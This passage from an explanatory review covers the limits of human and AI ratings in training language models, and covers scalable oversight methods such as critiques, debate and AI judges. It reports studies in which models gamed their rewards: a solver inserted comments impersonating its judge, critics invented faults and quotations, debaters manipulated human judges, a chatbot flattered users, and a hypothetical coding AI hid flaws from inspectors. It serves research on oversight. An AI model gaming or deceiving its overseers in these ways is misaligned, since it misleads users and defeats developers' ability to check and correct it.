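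In one of his examples, a falsehood is so widely believed that nobody at the AI company, including the raters, knows it is false, since AI companies don't employ experts in most subjects. In a worse case, the experts believe it too. In another example, a user asks which of several products to buy, and one of them involves slightly more slave labour. The user would want to avoid it, but even an expert would struggle to trace the difference, so the ratings don't reflect it and the model learns to ignore it. In the last, a rater scores a recommendation within minutes, but the recommended option, like leaded petrol, works well at first and does great damage over decades.

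Another commenter described a very capable AI that writes software. People inspect its programs for security holes and reward it when they find none. Once the AI can tell which holes the inspectors miss, this training rewards programs with holes too subtle to find as much as programs with none. Inspection results then improve each round, even if the programs still have holes.

The objection is strongest where the experts are wrong or the harm takes decades to appear. It's weaker for ordinary misconceptions, because a company can hire a specialist to check a sample of answers. Wentworth also listed invented citations, which raters reward because nobody has time to look them up, but researchers have looked them up and discovered the problem. He agrees that researchers can study such errors if they have a better standard than the training ratings, and names the weak-to-strong experiments as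 a good example.

Commenters also disagreed about how much past success proves. One argued that fixing failures works only because good behaviour carries over at least partly to new situations, so it might also carry over to dangerous ones. The other replied that each new level of ability brings new kinds of failure, and that fixing the old ones gives little evidence about what will happen at a level where a failure would kill everyone. Christiano's continuous training narrows this disagreement only for errors that people can see at each step.

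### Which errors repeated correction reaches

Suppose a model has 100 faults. Developers have a 50% chance of finding and fixing each of 90 of them in any round of testing, and a 1% chance for each of the other ten. The first round turns up about 45 faults. After ten rounds, about nine faults are left, almost all of them from the hard-to-find ten. The model is much better, but the eleventh round will probably find nothing, and the developers may take that as a sign that no faults are left.

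This example assumes that fixing one fault doesn't create another. In the simulated booking experiment, filtering out the chatbot's lies led it to talk users out of booking instead.

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations. Restoring the previous version removed the flattery from the product but didn't change what users reward, so a later update trained on the same kind of votes could bring it back. The lines researchers added to the simulated robot hand's scene were a more lasting fix because they corrected the ratings.

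Removing a known fault can make a model's answers worse. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied an artificial test case in which an unwanted trait went together with answer quality. They found that repeated rounds of RLHF did not reduce the trait without also lowering quality. A company facing this trade-off has a commercial reason to tolerate the trait.

Users later discover some rating errors themselves, as when people in Anthropic's study regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them. Asking users to rate the response again a week later would catch more of these regrets, but few of the false beliefs that users never discover.

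Repeated correction works well for a program that crashes, a dose that a pharmacist can check, or flattery that a bystander would notice. It works slowly when the harm is delayed. Christiano warns that people won't be able to recognise the effects of some bad actions for many years, and by then the world may be too complex for them to judge whether those effects are good or bad. If raters, developers and experts all believe a falsehood, retraining on more ratings makes the model repeat it more reliably until someone finds out that it's false.

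## Giving raters better help or replacing them

Retraining can't remove an error that nobody recognises, but with enough help raters might recognise it. One DeepMind researcher hoped to achieve this with oversight smarter than the model. Researchers call such help scalable oversight. The research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute gives two examples, an AI assistant that helps the rater and a debate between strong AI models that the rater judges. Developers can also replace the rater with another AI or an automatic check that supplies the reward.

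### Critiques and debate

In the simpler method, one model answers a question and another writes a critique of the answer. The rater reads both, checks the faults listed in the critique, and then gives a rating. This helps because checking a fault takes less work than finding it. Suppose an answer cites twelve sources and the rater has no time to open them all. If, according to the critique, the seventh source is about a different drug, the rater needs to open only that one.

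Developers can train the critic too, by rewarding it when its criticism persuades the rater. But then the critic's reward also depends on the rater's judgment, so the critic may learn to invent faults that sound real.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. A debater can defeat a false claim by finding just one step in the argument for it that the judge can see is wrong. In the full version, each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller part of the argument, until the remaining question is easy enough for the judge to answer directly.

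Both methods assume that true arguments are easier to defend than false ones, even before a judge who makes mistakes. If the true side wins 80% of debates on some kind of question, a debater free to choose its side does better by telling the truth. Even a 55% win rate would push training in the right direction. But if the judge favours the false side 70% of the time after hearing the best reply to it, training rewards the falsehood. Debate can therefore work with judges who aren't usually right on their own, as long as hearing both sides makes them right more often than not on every kind of question that matters.

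A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most experiments check only whether the verdict is right, not whether the judge found the real fault. A judge who rejects a faulty program because of an invented bug rewards the critic for inventing it. To help researchers test for this, the team collected solutions in which experts had marked the errors, along with arguments that identify the wrong fault in a program that is indeed faulty.

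### Experiments with human judges

The most recent test of debate's benefits is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants in each group started with a false general belief about their topic. They all chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

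With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, each participant questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could also be chance with fewer than a hundred people in each group.

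Combining judges' votes did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by their stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

The debaters in that experiment argued for assigned answers, and nobody had trained them to exploit human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side tries to do so. Language models debated who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, which meant relying on an early impression, using logical fallacies or needless jargon, or padding its speeches. The manipulative side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

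Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

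Recognising the manipulation seemed to help, but only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulating side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of an ordinary debater's gain. A trained debater might gain more, because training would favour whatever works best on its judges.

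Earlier results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a passage that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who was right half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar set-up and reported that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

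In the successful studies, the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, so debate could help by supplying missing facts. Those studies are a weaker test of item 20, which is about judges who hold a false belief or follow a bad habit. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closer by asking people about COVID-19. Debate again beat a single adviser, but the gain was largest (15.2%) for people who already held mainstream beliefs and smaller for those who most needed correcting.

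### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model trains against its judge for thousands of steps, which a single round of judging doesn't show. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, and the researchers used those answers to measure accuracy but not to train the model.

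Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution, and the judge read both. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. Both the judge's verdicts and the solver's answers stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

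The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticising. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

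They also tested the premise about truth more directly, by rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Debate can't fix a judge's mistake about the last, simplest question. In 2025, Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to limit the damage from such mistakes.

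The theory of debate starts from a long calculation, M, which breaks a hard question into a tree of smaller ones and puts only the smallest to a human, H. Theorists treat H as an oracle that answers questions with some randomness. Running all of M would take too long, so the debaters argue about which branch to examine, and the human answers only a few questions on it. The usual theory assumes that M would give a safe result if it ran in full with the human's actual answers. M can remove random errors by asking the same question enough times. To avoid systematic errors, it would have to find other questions that people answer correctly, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement.

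He therefore makes the weaker assumption that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn at random from a distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones.

Suppose Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it isn't. Bob may mark a set of questions, as long as a question drawn from μ has at most an ε chance of being in the set. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

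Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten of them. Alice falsely claims that 50 mg of a drug is a safe dose, and her case depends on one question that the human gets wrong. Bob marks that question, corrects the answer and wins. He can defeat any false argument this way, because the human makes at most ten mistakes in total.

Bob can attack true arguments in the same way. If Alice correctly claims that 5 mg is safe, but her case depends on one question, Bob can mark that question and reverse the human's correct answer. She is safer with a case that rests on 21 separate questions and holds as long as most of the answers favour her, because Bob can reverse ten and she still wins eleven to ten. With 20 questions, he can force a tie. The protocol blocks conclusions that depend on human error, but it also blocks true conclusions that have too little independent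 support.

Bob can't write out his marks if there are billions of possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. The protocol restarts Cliff from the same saved state for each question and asks whether to mark it, so the marks can't change to suit the debate. It also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to spread this work over the debate. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds when the debaters have limited computing power. In that case, they could allow only for sets of errors with an efficient description.

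Choosing μ is a more basic difficulty, because it could describe either the questions people ordinarily face or the ones trained debaters ask them, and these may be very different. Debaters may steer towards strange questions that together make up less than 1% of ordinary ones. People could then be wrong about every question in the debate without violating the assumption. Bob could also overwrite every answer, so Alice could never win. Developers can observe the questions debaters ask and could define μ by those, but people may be wrong about far more than 1% of them.

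The cryptographer Wei Dai illustrated the problem with an oracle that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant one. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the oracle, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

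Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions we care about have no answer key. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with the originals, which would give some idea of ε if μ were known. This comparison misses any mistake that the larger team also makes. Alternatively, Irving suggested, developers could raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. He admitted that this isn't ideal. It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate.

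Dai worries more broadly that debate will confront people with questions unlike any they have considered, which might take years of philosophical thought to answer well. Irving compares our theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a large domain. People could see its limits long before they had a replacement. In the same way, debaters might at least convince people that a question is beyond the range where human judgment is reliable. People would then have to do without an answer, even if the AI knew it. Irving thinks this may be good enough, unless competition forces people to act on such questions anyway. Dai doubts that we can tell where our philosophical theories stop working.

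### Confirmation bias

Even good evidence won't help if people read it as support for what they already think. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot did alone. This looked like evidence that people can use a model's knowledge while catching its mistakes.

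Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. People may have sent more messages because the questions were harder, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering if they knew and otherwise trusting the chatbot.

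With that strategy, the pair can outscore both the person and the chatbot without the person really checking the chatbot's answers. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question scores 70%. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the chatbot's answers for the rest, together they score 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. Once a better chatbot knows everything the person knows, the person catches none of its mistakes. The reanalysis found no such pattern on the other task, which asked questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed.

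In the first of two new experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. A second group also saw a short AI-written argument for each option and scored 73%, about the same as the model alone.

People had far more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and did about 20 minutes of online research on each question. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%.

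After the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would usually become less confident in wrong answers on average. Suppose you start 75% confident, and research exposes a fifth of the wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Your confidence should rise to 79% when you find nothing and fall to zero when you find an error, so your average confidence in wrong answers should drop to about 63%. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation.

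GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and those may have been unusually misleading. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions suggested for those twelve were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The participants were not specialists, the models are old, and neither experiment tested a debate with several turns. The result still matters for oversight of very capable models, because raters who know that a model is nearly always right will have more reason to trust it when it's wrong.

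### Mistakes that survive review

Companies now want AI systems to do safety research, which would require people to judge very difficult work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

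They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge with a consistent bias, such as deciding how far a test on a small model applies to a powerful one. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, because of the adverse selection that Tyre described. Those mistakes would then be in the research that people rely on to decide whether an AI is safe.

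Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to find. Some won't resemble human mistakes, so reviewers won't know to look for them. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. AI systems may produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of it may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

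Many AI-written papers may also share a hidden flaw. Suppose you think a new model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. Ten papers then report good news, and an unsafe model would have produced each result only half the time. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it's false, every model passes. Then the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%, even though no paper contains a mistake in its own reasoning.

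Debate would help only partly. It can break a large judgment into smaller ones, but some of those will still be hard, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. In most sciences, later results would expose the mistake, but here people might deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

This is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes would be. One commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an online post about the paper, thought the paper focuses too much on misjudging evidence and too little on the evidence being bad. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks we have "a real shot" at automating this work safely, partly because AI could first do much of the research that is easier to check, and the results could help people automate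 the rest. He also thinks failure is plausible.

### AI judges and written principles

Instead of helping raters, developers can replace them with a language model that reads the outputs and scores them. They often give the model written principles to apply. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. By 2026, using AI feedback was ordinary practice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that companies' training pipelines often use human or AI feedback. Developers seldom publish how much of each they use.

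An AI judge doesn't get tired, click the wrong button or skip a long document, as a person paid per example might. Written principles can also correct mistakes that people would acknowledge on reflection. For example, a company that knows its raters reward irrelevant citations can write a rule against doing so, and the judge can apply it to every answer. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that played the part of people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

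But AI judges learned from human writing, so they can share false beliefs that are common in it, and the people who write the principles can be wrong too. AI judges also share some of human raters' biases. The critic in the DeepMind experiment won by writing at length, and the order of the answers affects AI judges' verdicts too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of the stronger judges it tested, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

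AI judges also make new errors. The one at DeepMind fell for a solution that pretended to be the rater, which would hardly fool a human. Copies of one model also make nearly the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges that were all copies of Qwen3. By the formula given earlier for correlated votes, a thousand judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent ones. Mixing different models helps less than one might expect. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three different judges was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

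Debate is also less reliable with AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Item 20 refers to human operators, but its argument applies to any judge with predictable errors. An AI judge may be easier to exploit than a person, because the policy can try millions of outputs on it and the two may be built similarly. But developers can retrain an AI judge once they discover an error, which is harder with people.

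### Automatic checks

Rewards that a program can verify are now standard for training on mathematics and code, and Liu and colleagues credit them with recent advances in mathematical and computational reasoning. Neither a confident tone nor the user's agreement with the answer affects an automatic check.

People still decide what to check, and they can make systematic mistakes in that choice, as with Wen and colleagues' two-test rule for programs. Checking the final answer also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. In the DeepMind experiment, the model trained on known answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was larger than for the models trained with an AI judge.

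Automatic checks are most useful where people can state exactly what a right answer is. Such checks can test whether a program returns the right number, but not whether a user was fair to their sister or whether a safety argument holds. To train models on those questions, developers still need a human or an AI to judge the answers.
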